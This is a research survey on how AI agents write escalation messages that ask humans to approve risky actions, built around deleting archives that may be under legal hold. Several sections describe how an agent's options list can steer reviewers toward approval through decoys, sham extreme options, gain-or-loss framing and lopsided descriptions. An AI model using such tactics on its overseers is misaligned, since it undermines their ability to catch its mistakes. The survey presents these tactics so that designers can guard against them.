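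The agent in this example is 99% sure that deletion will turn out to be the right choice. Many agents ask only when their confidence falls below a threshold, such as 90%, and an agent like that would delete the archives without asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises such thresholds because they ignore the stakes. The lawyers' answer is also worth most when the two options are equally good, rather than when the agent is most unsure whether there is a hold. It is worth $394 if the chance of a hold is 0.1%, peaks at $5,910 when the chance is 1.5% and the options are equally good, and falls to $3,000 when the chance is 50%, because by then the company would obviously buy storage anyway.

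Dong and colleagues had language models calculate whether a question was worth asking. The model lists possible questions and estimates how likely each answer is and how it would change the decision. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for taking the user's time. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, the model acts without asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The probabilities came from the model itself, though, so the method can be no better than the model's estimates.

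*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also accounts for what an agent can learn by acting and letting the user correct the result. That may be the easiest way to find out whether someone likes a draft email, but correcting an agent after it has deleted archives won't bring them back.

### What to leave out

Whether the disk fills in eight hours or ten doesn't affect the choice, because the company can delete the archives or buy storage well within eight hours. An estimate of "about nine hours" is precise enough. The difference would matter only if the lawyers needed most of that time to reply.

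An uncertainty can have a large effect on costs without changing the best decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that blends candy. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the factory's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so the planner loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the recipe. In the storage example, at a 1% risk, deletion would remain the cheaper gamble if the quote for extra storage were $5,000 or $7,000, but not if it were below $4,000.

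Agents are not yet good at telling which missing facts would change the decision. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in which a person, or a model imitating one, knew facts that the agent's records lacked. Some of these facts changed the best plan, and others were look-alikes that did not. In one task, vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00, which changed the best routes, while vehicle 2 had to return by 10:40, which did not. Three of the four models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, asked questions regularly, and the fourth asked almost none. Before proposing a plan, the three that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the look-alikes.

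On larger tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of what mattered. When the models had every fact at the start, 5–28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask.

These agents asked questions before planning rather than writing escalation messages, but both tasks require identifying which unknowns matter. For each thing the agent does not know, a developer could have it write down which option would be best under each possible answer. If the same option is best under every answer, the agent should leave that uncertainty out of the message.

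### Reversal conditions

Once the agent has found a key uncertainty, it can tell the reader what the answer would change:

> If the archives are on the legal team's list of records to keep, I recommend buying extra storage for $6,000 instead.

This is a reversal condition, like the one in the I-PASS version of the message. It can concern a fact that is already true and that somebody nearby already knows, whereas a contingency plan covers something that may happen later. Similarly, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203, instructs intelligence analysts to identify "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments" where appropriate.

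Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that every consequential choice an agent makes should carry a reversal condition. Without one, nobody can tell a considered decision from a rubber stamp, which he defines as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. He proposes recording the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence with reasons for it, and the reversal condition, which he calls the falsifier.

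His worked example is about how a mobile app should keep users logged in. The options are short-lived digital passes that the app keeps renewing, long-lived passes, and a session that the company's server tracks. The record recommends renewable passes because they suit mobile apps and because a thief could do more damage with a long-lived pass. Confidence is medium-high rather than high because the team has never built the safeguards that detect a stolen renewal pass. Under the record's falsifier, the recommendation changes to the server session if a security review requires the company to be able to cut off a user immediately, or if the company drops the mobile app for a website.

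A reader who has just come from the security review can use that record without knowing much else about logins. Lumbroso contrasts it with a falsifier that says a wrong choice would mean a week of work and force every user to log in again. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't help the reader tell whether the choice is wrong. This error is easy to make. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from his own projects, all ten described the consequences of being wrong instead of a condition that would show the choice was wrong. In the storage message, "if I am wrong, we could face a $400,000 penalty" would be the same error.

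A confidence score is much harder than a reversal condition for a reader to combine with what they already know. Suppose the person on duty heard last week that a former customer is suing over cancelled orders. If the message gives only a confidence of 99%, the reader can't tell whether the agent already took that lawsuit into account, or how far to lower the figure if it didn't. With the reversal condition, the reader knows to ask whether the lawsuit covers these logs, and knows what to do if it does.

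The condition also helps the agent get a useful reply. When 19 people answered Tang's planning agent, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A reader who presses Deny on the storage message may likewise not tell the agent what was wrong. The condition lets the agent ask "Are these archives on the list?", which is easier to answer than "Why did you refuse?"

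Lumbroso's position paper is based on one practitioner's experience, and he did not test whether the record improves oversight. A reversal condition also covers only what the agent thought of, and readers could mistake it for a complete list of what might go wrong. Whether the model would really change its recommendation if the condition were met is a separate question for whoever trains and checks it. Still, the reasoning behind reversal conditions seems sound. People can add most to an agent's decision when they know something it doesn't, and with a reversal condition, they can see which knowledge to use.

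### Numbers and words for probability

The agent also has to say how likely the condition is. ICD 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for this, with two interchangeable sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
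| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Readers do not reliably understand these words as the directive intends. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The researchers scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% instead of the official 5–20% would score 53%. The average score was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

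Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up did not help much. People seldom look. In an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, which Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened the table only one time in eight. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that people take high probabilities to be lower than the writer meant, and low ones to be higher.

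When one mistake would cost far more than the other, as in the storage decision, the message needs to give the probability as a number. In ICD 203, "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, and over that range the expected cost of deleting the archives runs from $4,000 to $20,000. Extra storage costs $6,000, so even a reader who knows the definition can't tell from the phrase whether the company should delete them.

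Analysts have reasons for avoiding numbers. One who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, and complains that its scale requires overly fine distinctions about human behaviour. An agent will produce a figure whenever a developer tells it to, so false precision is a greater danger with agents than with analysts.

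ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence. The agent could follow the same rule by writing, "There is about a 1% chance of a legal hold. I have little confidence in that estimate because I cannot open the legal team's list." Without the second sentence, a reader might think the agent had checked the list.

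### How people read a model's doubts

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different opening phrases and found that people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's". Few writers would expect "sure" and "certain" to differ so much. "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, got 68%.

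Before their experiment with links, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) whether such phrases help people catch errors. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI that was right half the time. One group saw plain answers. In two others, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. The d′ values below were calculated from the published averages using the earlier formula.

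| What people saw | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 11.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 7.8% | 43.6% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 10.8% | 52.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 5.2% | 32.8% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 16.9% | 48.0% | 0.91 |

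Within each group, a hedge made people reject more answers, both right and wrong. The hedges were placed at random, so as expected, they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the first-person group did this better than the plain group, even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps seeing the AI occasionally express doubt made them more careful throughout. Their overall accuracy was 72.8%, significantly better than the plain group's 63.9% but about the same as the 74.2% for people with no AI. Analyzing right and wrong answers separately was exploratory, so the d′ values are only a rough guide.

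People also explained the doubt differently depending on the kind of hedge. About 21% of the first-person group attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. An escalation message can prevent this confusion by stating the source of the doubt. For example, "It is unclear whether a legal hold applies" suggests that nobody knows, whereas "I cannot open the legal team's list" shows that somebody else can find out.

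In Kim's experiment the hedges were uninformative by design. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined hedges that reflect the model's real uncertainty. They asked 301 people to judge how likely an AI's answers were to be right, and compared those judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers internally. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models' probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked it higher only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

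Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which ones were correct. An agent that expands "I have not checked for a legal hold" into three paragraphs of background could therefore make a deletion look safer.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. People judged the AI's answers more accurately, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. When participants chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that a recommendation is doubtful helps little if the reader has no better answer, which is another reason to tell readers what to check as well as how unsure the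 agent is.

### How far to trust the agent's own number

The storage decision depends on whether the chance of a hold is 1% or 1.5%. A model's estimate could settle that only if the model were very well calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Recent measurements show that models are not that well calibrated.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. The accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its stated confidence. If an agent were 99% confident that no hold exists, but such claims were right only 82% of the time, deleting the archives would have an expected cost of $72,000.

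Calibration varies widely with the model and the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated overall. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 or 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, though GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point at the highest level of confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst in the study. A company that uses a cheap model to write escalation messages may get much worse confidence estimates.

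Badly calibrated scores can still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, then attempted 87 of them. Its estimates had a ranking score of 0.714, meaning that if you picked one conjecture it settled and one it didn't at random, there was about a 71% chance that the settled one had the higher estimate. A company could use scores like these to decide which messages a senior person should read first, but not to determine whether a risk is below 1.5%.

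Where possible, the agent should take its estimate from records instead of its own impression. Suppose that 3 of the last 300 archives the company checked were under a legal hold. That is 1%, and the reader can see where it comes from. But with so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, which is on both sides of the threshold. The honest conclusion is that the agent cannot settle the matter by estimating, and somebody should ask the lawyers. This part of the storage message might read:

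> I don't know whether these archives are under a legal hold. I put the chance at about 1%, because 3 of the last 300 archives we checked were, but that figure may not apply to these logs. I can't open the legal team's list, so could you please ask them before approving? If the archives are on the list, or you have reason to think the chance is above 1.5%, I would recommend buying extra storage for $6,000 instead.

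### General disclaimers

Many AI products express uncertainty with a standard line such as "AI can make mistakes". This gives people no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. It may have no effect, or at most make them more suspicious of every recommendation.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026) reports a small study in which 52 people rated short passages of advice about money, health and AI. The passages had either no disclaimer or one in small print at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Trust was high overall, at 3.94 out of 5, and Todkar concludes that the disclaimers did not substantially reduce it. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people felt influenced by it. Some participants took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty, and one reported more confidence in the AI because it seemed aware of its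 limits.

The evidence is thin. Todkar does not report average trust with and without a disclaimer, and participants only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether disclaimers changed anyone's decisions. Participants also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, almost as high as the 3.40 for bold print, which suggests they were poor judges of what had influenced them. But the comment about honesty points to a risk for escalation messages. A reader who sees "this recommendation may be inaccurate" might think the agent is being careful and approve the deletion without knowing there is a list to check.

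## Choosing and presenting the alternatives

A reader who doubts the storage recommendation still has to do something about the disk. If the message offers only Approve and Deny, a reader who overrules the agent has to come up with another plan before orders stop, which is much more work than approving. Listing alternatives lets the reader choose another plan without having to devise one.

The storage agent could offer four:

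- Rent extra storage, for the $6,000 quoted earlier.
- Compress the archives, which may not finish before the disk fills.
- Pause some logging so that the disk fills more slowly, which weakens security monitoring.
- Ask the lawyers first, and decide when they answer.

A list also lets the reader check what the agent ruled out and why. Suppose the agent rejected compression because it would take one machine about 12 hours. A reader who knows that three other machines are idle can correct the agent's reasoning, but only if the message includes it.

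### An alternative has to be worth choosing

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to compare the AI's choice with another option. Their 628 participants tried to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old retiree who wanted more muscle and flexibility. Unaided people get about 30% of such choices right. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time.

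One group got no AI help. Another saw the AI's recommendation with reasons for it. The other three saw a contrastive explanation, which gives reasons for preferring the AI's choice to a particular alternative. For the retiree, the AI suggested pilates, with the explanation that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates would do more for flexibility. The alternative was the exercise that a model of human choices predicted people would pick, a random exercise, or the participant's own first choice.

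| What people saw | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with their own first choice | 59% | 43% |

People learned more about exercise from the contrast with a predicted human choice than from one-sided reasons, but none of the contrasts significantly reduced overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues had thought a second option might reduce it because Lu and colleagues had found that a second opinion sometimes does. They suggest it failed here because the other option was even worse. When the AI was wrong, the predicted human choice was also wrong, and less tempting.

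This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the explanations always supported the AI's choice, which could also have kept people from switching. When the AI was wrong, a random pick from the other six exercises would be the right one about one time in six. Overreliance was slightly lower in the group shown random alternatives, but this is only a weak hint because the difference was well within chance.

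The right answer was always one of the seven exercises on the menu. When the AI was wrong, people who used it found that answer only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. So readers may well overlook a good option unless the message draws attention to it. People who saw two options before deciding felt freer in their choices than those who saw one, but they followed wrong advice about as often. A company that asked its staff whether they felt in control could therefore easily conclude that a list of options was helping them reject wrong advice when it wasn't.

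The agent should therefore include at least one alternative that a reasonable person might choose. Renting storage qualifies because it becomes the cheaper choice if the chance of a legal hold is above 1.5%. Asking the lawyers also qualifies, and it had by far the lowest expected cost in the earlier calculation. If the agent listed only compression and letting the disk fill, deletion would look like the only sensible plan.

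A developer could have the agent complete the sentence "Choose this if..." for each alternative, using a condition that might be true. "Rent storage if you know of a lawsuit that might involve these logs" passes this test, but "Let the disk fill if you don't mind losing orders" does not. If no alternative passes, the agent should say it found none instead of adding a weak one to make the list look balanced.

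### How a list can steer the reader

An agent that lists options decides which ones appear, how many there are and in what order. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls language models "emergent choice architects" because they make these decisions without anyone having planned the result. A list can therefore favour the recommendation unintentionally. Most of the evidence comes from shopping experiments, which show that lists can change choices. Shopping seldom has a wrong answer, so these experiments don't measure how often lists cause mistakes.

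An agent can steer people by putting a sham option on either side of the one it favours. Deleting the archives looks drastic next to renting storage, but moderate if the agent also lists "delete the archives and every backup" and "let the disk fill" as the extremes. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect was stronger when the options differed in many respects and when those differences were not expressed as numbers, both of which are common in escalation messages. However, the size of the effect varied greatly with the design of the experiment, and different ways of measuring it sometimes led to contradictory conclusions.

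A decoy is an option that resembles the favoured one but is plainly worse. The storage agent might add "delete the newer archives", which is just as permanent and frees less space. This makes deleting the old archives look good by comparison. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested decoys on 2,293 people, most of whom chose among three versions of a product such as a laptop or an apartment. For example, one apartment was larger, another was better located, and the decoy was slightly worse than one of them in both size and location. People chose the option that the decoy was meant to help about 1.5 times as often as its rival.

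Earlier attempts to produce a decoy effect had often failed. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with options that people could see, taste or recognise, and found no such effect. A mouldy orange did not make a fresh one more popular, and adding an unappealing second brand of spring water cut the first brand's share from 70% to 52%. Decoys did work when the options were described in numbers. Adding a slightly worse version of a risky gamble raised the share of people who chose the original gamble from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the odds instead, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

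Hasan and colleagues found an effect with bar graphs as well, but it was weaker than with numbers. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, found that decoys and middle positions reliably help the favoured option against its rival but only weakly increase its overall share. So a decoy may hurt the rival more than it helps the recommendation, which is still bad if the rival is the right choice. The system can remove decoys automatically by dropping any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none.

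Defaults can have a larger effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of people chose to donate when that was the default, 79% when they had to make an active choice and 42% when the default was not to donate. A meta-analysis of 58 studies, summarised by Columbia Business School, found that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one about 27% more often on average. However, several of those studies found no significant effect, and two found the opposite effect.

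Time pressure may explain some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which people who had to decide quickly followed the default more, while the default had little or no effect on those with more time. A person on duty with a queue of other messages will often decide quickly, so the screen should not preselect "Delete the archives" or assign it to the Enter key.

Position in the list seems to matter less to people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes order effects in people as typically modest and context-dependent, but found some very large ones in AI models choosing products. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, favoured the first product by 90 percentage points. A company that has a second model review the list should therefore shuffle it and ask again. For people, order matters more if the list contains a decoy. In Hasan's experiment,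 the favoured option beat its rival 66% of the time when the decoy came first and the favoured option second, but 56% of the time when the favoured option came first and the decoy last. Alphabetical order, which Buçinca and colleagues used for their exercises, prevents the agent from arranging each list to suit its recommendation.

The agent can also describe one option by its gains and another by its losses. People prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat". *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested this with text from a language model. In the study, 529 people chose among four coffees or four hotels. In each set, two options had an environmental advantage, such as recycled packaging. Stating the advantage plainly made little difference compared with not mentioning it. When the text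 described the benefit, such as less waste going to landfill, 69% chose one of the greener options. When it said that other customers had chosen the product for this reason, 67% did.

The effect held for both coffee and hotels. Some of it may have come from new information, since not everyone thinks of landfill when they read about packaging. But an agent could easily do the same with the storage options by writing that deletion "saves $6,000" and that renting "could waste $6,000". Both phrases describe the same $6,000, and both favour deletion. A line such as "most companies delete logs of this age" would add social pressure without giving the reader any information about these logs.

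### How many options to show

Choice overload is the idea that too many options leave people less satisfied or stop them from choosing. The results of two large meta-analyses seem to conflict. Research Live's *New frontiers* describes the first, in which Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but more choice hurt in some experiments and helped in others. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant effect once they accounted for the circumstances. Overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they hope to decide with little effort.

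All four could easily apply to the person on duty, so the second result is probably the better guide. Neither meta-analysis measured whether people chose correctly, and many of the experiments used far longer lists than an agent would write. There is little direct evidence on short lists. In Halimeh's 40-person pilot study, some participants felt overwhelmed by six options, so the researchers used four. Anthropic's developer documentation limits its agent's multiple-choice questions to between two and four options each.

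Long lists may also make drastic options more acceptable. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people choose more extreme options from larger sets, because a larger set tends to contain several extreme options, which makes each look less unusual. A list with four kinds of deletion could make deleting the archives seem ordinary. A recommendation with two or three alternatives seems a reasonable limit, though no experiment has established the best number for escalation messages.

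"Do nothing" should also have its own line, because that is what happens if the reader rejects the recommendation and chooses nothing else. But it should not count as the real alternative, because almost any plan looks good compared with losing a night's orders.

The reader also needs a way to answer "none of these", preferably with space to describe another plan. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts text, because the agent's options won't always cover what users want. A similar LangChain tool always includes one, according to its instructions, *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*. With that choice, the reader of the storage message could suggest spreading the compression over the idle machines. The agent still needs to offer a viable alternative, though, since most people in Buçinca's experiment failed to find the right exercise even when it was on the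 menu.

### The same fields for every option

Even an honest set of options can favour the recommendation if the agent describes it in more detail than the others:

> **Delete the archives (recommended):** This takes ten minutes, costs nothing, frees plenty of space and keeps orders running all night.
> **Rent extra storage:** This is expensive.
> **Ask the lawyers first:** This could cause delays.

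All of this may be true, but the reader learns four advantages of deletion and none of its drawbacks. The other options get one drawback each, without a figure. "Expensive" leaves out that $6,000 may be much less than a night's orders are worth, and "delays" leaves out the nine hours available. Going by the persuasion research, this imbalance will probably win approvals. Making every description equally long would not fix it, because text length did not predict what people chose in Halimeh's experiments.

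A better approach is to give the same facts about every option. The times below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Cost | Can we undo it? | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the lawyers first | None | Yes | Unknown, but we have about nine hours | They may not answer before the disk fills |
| Delete the archives now (recommended) | None | No | Ten minutes | A lawsuit may require us to keep them |
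| Pause some logging | None | We can restart logging, but not recover what we missed | Five minutes, and gains us about four hours | We could miss a break-in |
| Rent extra storage | $6,000 | We can cancel, but not get the money back | One hour | We may not have needed it |
| Do nothing | Lost orders | Orders can resume once we free space | Orders halt in about nine hours | Customers may not come back |

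> **Ruled out:** Compressing the archives would take about 12 hours on one machine, so it probably wouldn't finish in time.
> **Something else:** You can tell me what you would prefer.

The table makes this recommendation easy to overrule. Deletion is the only option marked "No" under "Can we undo it?", and asking the lawyers first has no drawback. The reader can also see that two options can be combined, because pausing some logging would give the lawyers about four more hours. An agent that filled in the table before settling on a recommendation might notice this itself and recommend asking first.

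The company should choose the columns in advance. If the agent could choose them for each decision, it might keep only cost and time, and deletion would look better than renting in both. The agent should write "unknown" where it lacks a fact, as it does for the lawyers' reply, because a blank cell or a confident guess could make an option look safer than it is. Software can check that every cell has an entry, but not that the entry under "Main risk" is the main one. If the agent wrote "restoring old reports will be harder" in the deletion row, the table would look complete but omit the lawsuit again.

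## Order, length and the effort of saying no

The options table labels deletion as recommended, so the reader learns the agent's preference before comparing the options. That can mislead people, as a wrong diagnosis misled medical students who heard it before examining their patient. The agent could put the facts first and its recommendation last, but a reader in a hurry will skip to the end, so the order matters only if the system withholds the recommendation at first.

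### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Designs that do this are a kind of cognitive forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, use the term for designs that compel people to engage with a task before they can proceed. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first guess. The most direct version for AI makes the reader commit to a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

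Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this version and two milder ones with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested a swap and picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

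The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove, with the three forcing designs combined.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | Chose correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. By the same rough calculation, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

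The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute, although it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. The average ratings were close. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Some dislike would be unsurprising, since *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes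 an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. On the easier measure in the table, both groups improved by similar amounts.

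### Combining independent judgments

A stricter approach is never to show the first person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* proposes that a human and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer either.

The researchers simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and criminal rearrests, pairing people who had judged the same case without help. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

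But it was worse at catching the AI's mistakes, doing about 12 points worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right, and came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

People who had already formed an opinion tended to keep it when the AI disagreed. They adopted the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it was right, but rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Some cases seem to mislead both humans and AIs, so a second human often repeats the AI's mistake.

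This makes the procedure a poor choice for permanent actions. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as overruling a right one, then on these averages ordinary advice is better once the AI is wrong more than about 8% of the time. A company could instead let a single disagreement stop the action. With only two possible answers, that amounts to following the unaided human. In these datasets, unaided humans caught about five more of every 100 wrong answers than people with AI advice, but also rejected five or six more of every 100 right ones. With the same ten-to-one weighting, following the unaided human is better than ordinary advice if the AI is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

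Independent judgment also requires people who can judge the case. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51% of the time, and three of the seven versions of AI advice with explanations beat the procedure. The procedure also takes more staff time, because a second person has to settle each disagreement between the first person and the AI. They disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. One way to limit the extra work is to save senior staff for the tiebreaks. For example, the person on duty could judge the storage problem alone and call the head of operations only if the agent disagreed.

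### Feedback on the reader's own reasoning

Asking for the reader's view first also gives the agent something to respond to. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people, most of them experienced investors, managed a simulated portfolio of funds. In one round, they could press a button for recommended trades. In another, they wrote down what they planned to do and why, and the AI added comments to their text that pointed out gaps, such as two funds that covered the same industry.

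People took 17.5 minutes when they wrote a plan and 8.6 minutes when they were given recommendations. Writing the plan accounted for almost all of the extra time. They also examined more of the 31 available funds when they wrote a plan, 20 on average compared with 13. After reading the comments, they made 23% of their trades outside their original plan, whereas in the recommendation round 45% of trades came directly from the AI's recommendations.

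More people were confident in their decisions with recommendations (86%) than with comments (67%), but fewer were satisfied once they saw how their portfolios had performed (43%, against 67%). Participants were evenly split over which AI they preferred. With so few people, no statistical tests and no single correct portfolio, the study can't show whether comments help people reject bad advice. It does suggest that comments take longer, adding about nine minutes to a complicated decision.

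In the storage example, the reader might write, "Delete them, nobody uses those logs." The agent could reply that it has no record of anyone opening the logs this year but can't tell whether the lawyers need them. That reply is harder to dismiss than a general warning because it addresses the reader's own reason.

### When to hold the recommendation back

Buçinca's figures give a rough estimate of when the delay is worthwhile. Forcing stopped people from following 16 of every 100 wrong suggestions, but led them to reject about five more of every 100 right ones. If both mistakes were equally harmful, forcing would help only when the AI was wrong more than about 24% of the time. If following a wrong suggestion were ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold would drop to about 3%. These figures come from choices about food and leave out the reader's time, but they suggest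 limiting the practice to decisions where a wrong approval would be very harmful.

There also has to be time, and the reader has to be able to form a sensible view. The storage decision meets the first condition easily, with nine hours left. It meets the second only if the agent supplies the facts, because a reader who has never heard of the archives can't do much more than guess. The opening message might be:

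> The disk will fill in about nine hours, and then orders will stop. We could free space by deleting log archives, but we can't undo that, and we may have to keep them for a lawsuit. The table below lists this and our other options. Which would you choose, and what would you check first?

The table would not show the word "recommended" until the reader had replied. A subject line such as "Approve deletion of archives?" would reveal the recommendation before the reader opened the message, while "Disk full in nine hours" would not.

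If the disk were going to fill in ten minutes, the agent should show its recommendation at once, and preferably recommend something the company can undo. It also isn't worth withholding a recommendation to restart a crashed program until the human has written an opinion. People who were often asked for written opinions would soon answer carelessly, as with read-backs.

### Overruling out of habit

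The testers in Anthropic's permission study approved almost everything, but frequent overruling is not necessarily a sign of healthy scepticism either. Drug-safety alerts are an example. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn that the patient has an allergy, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

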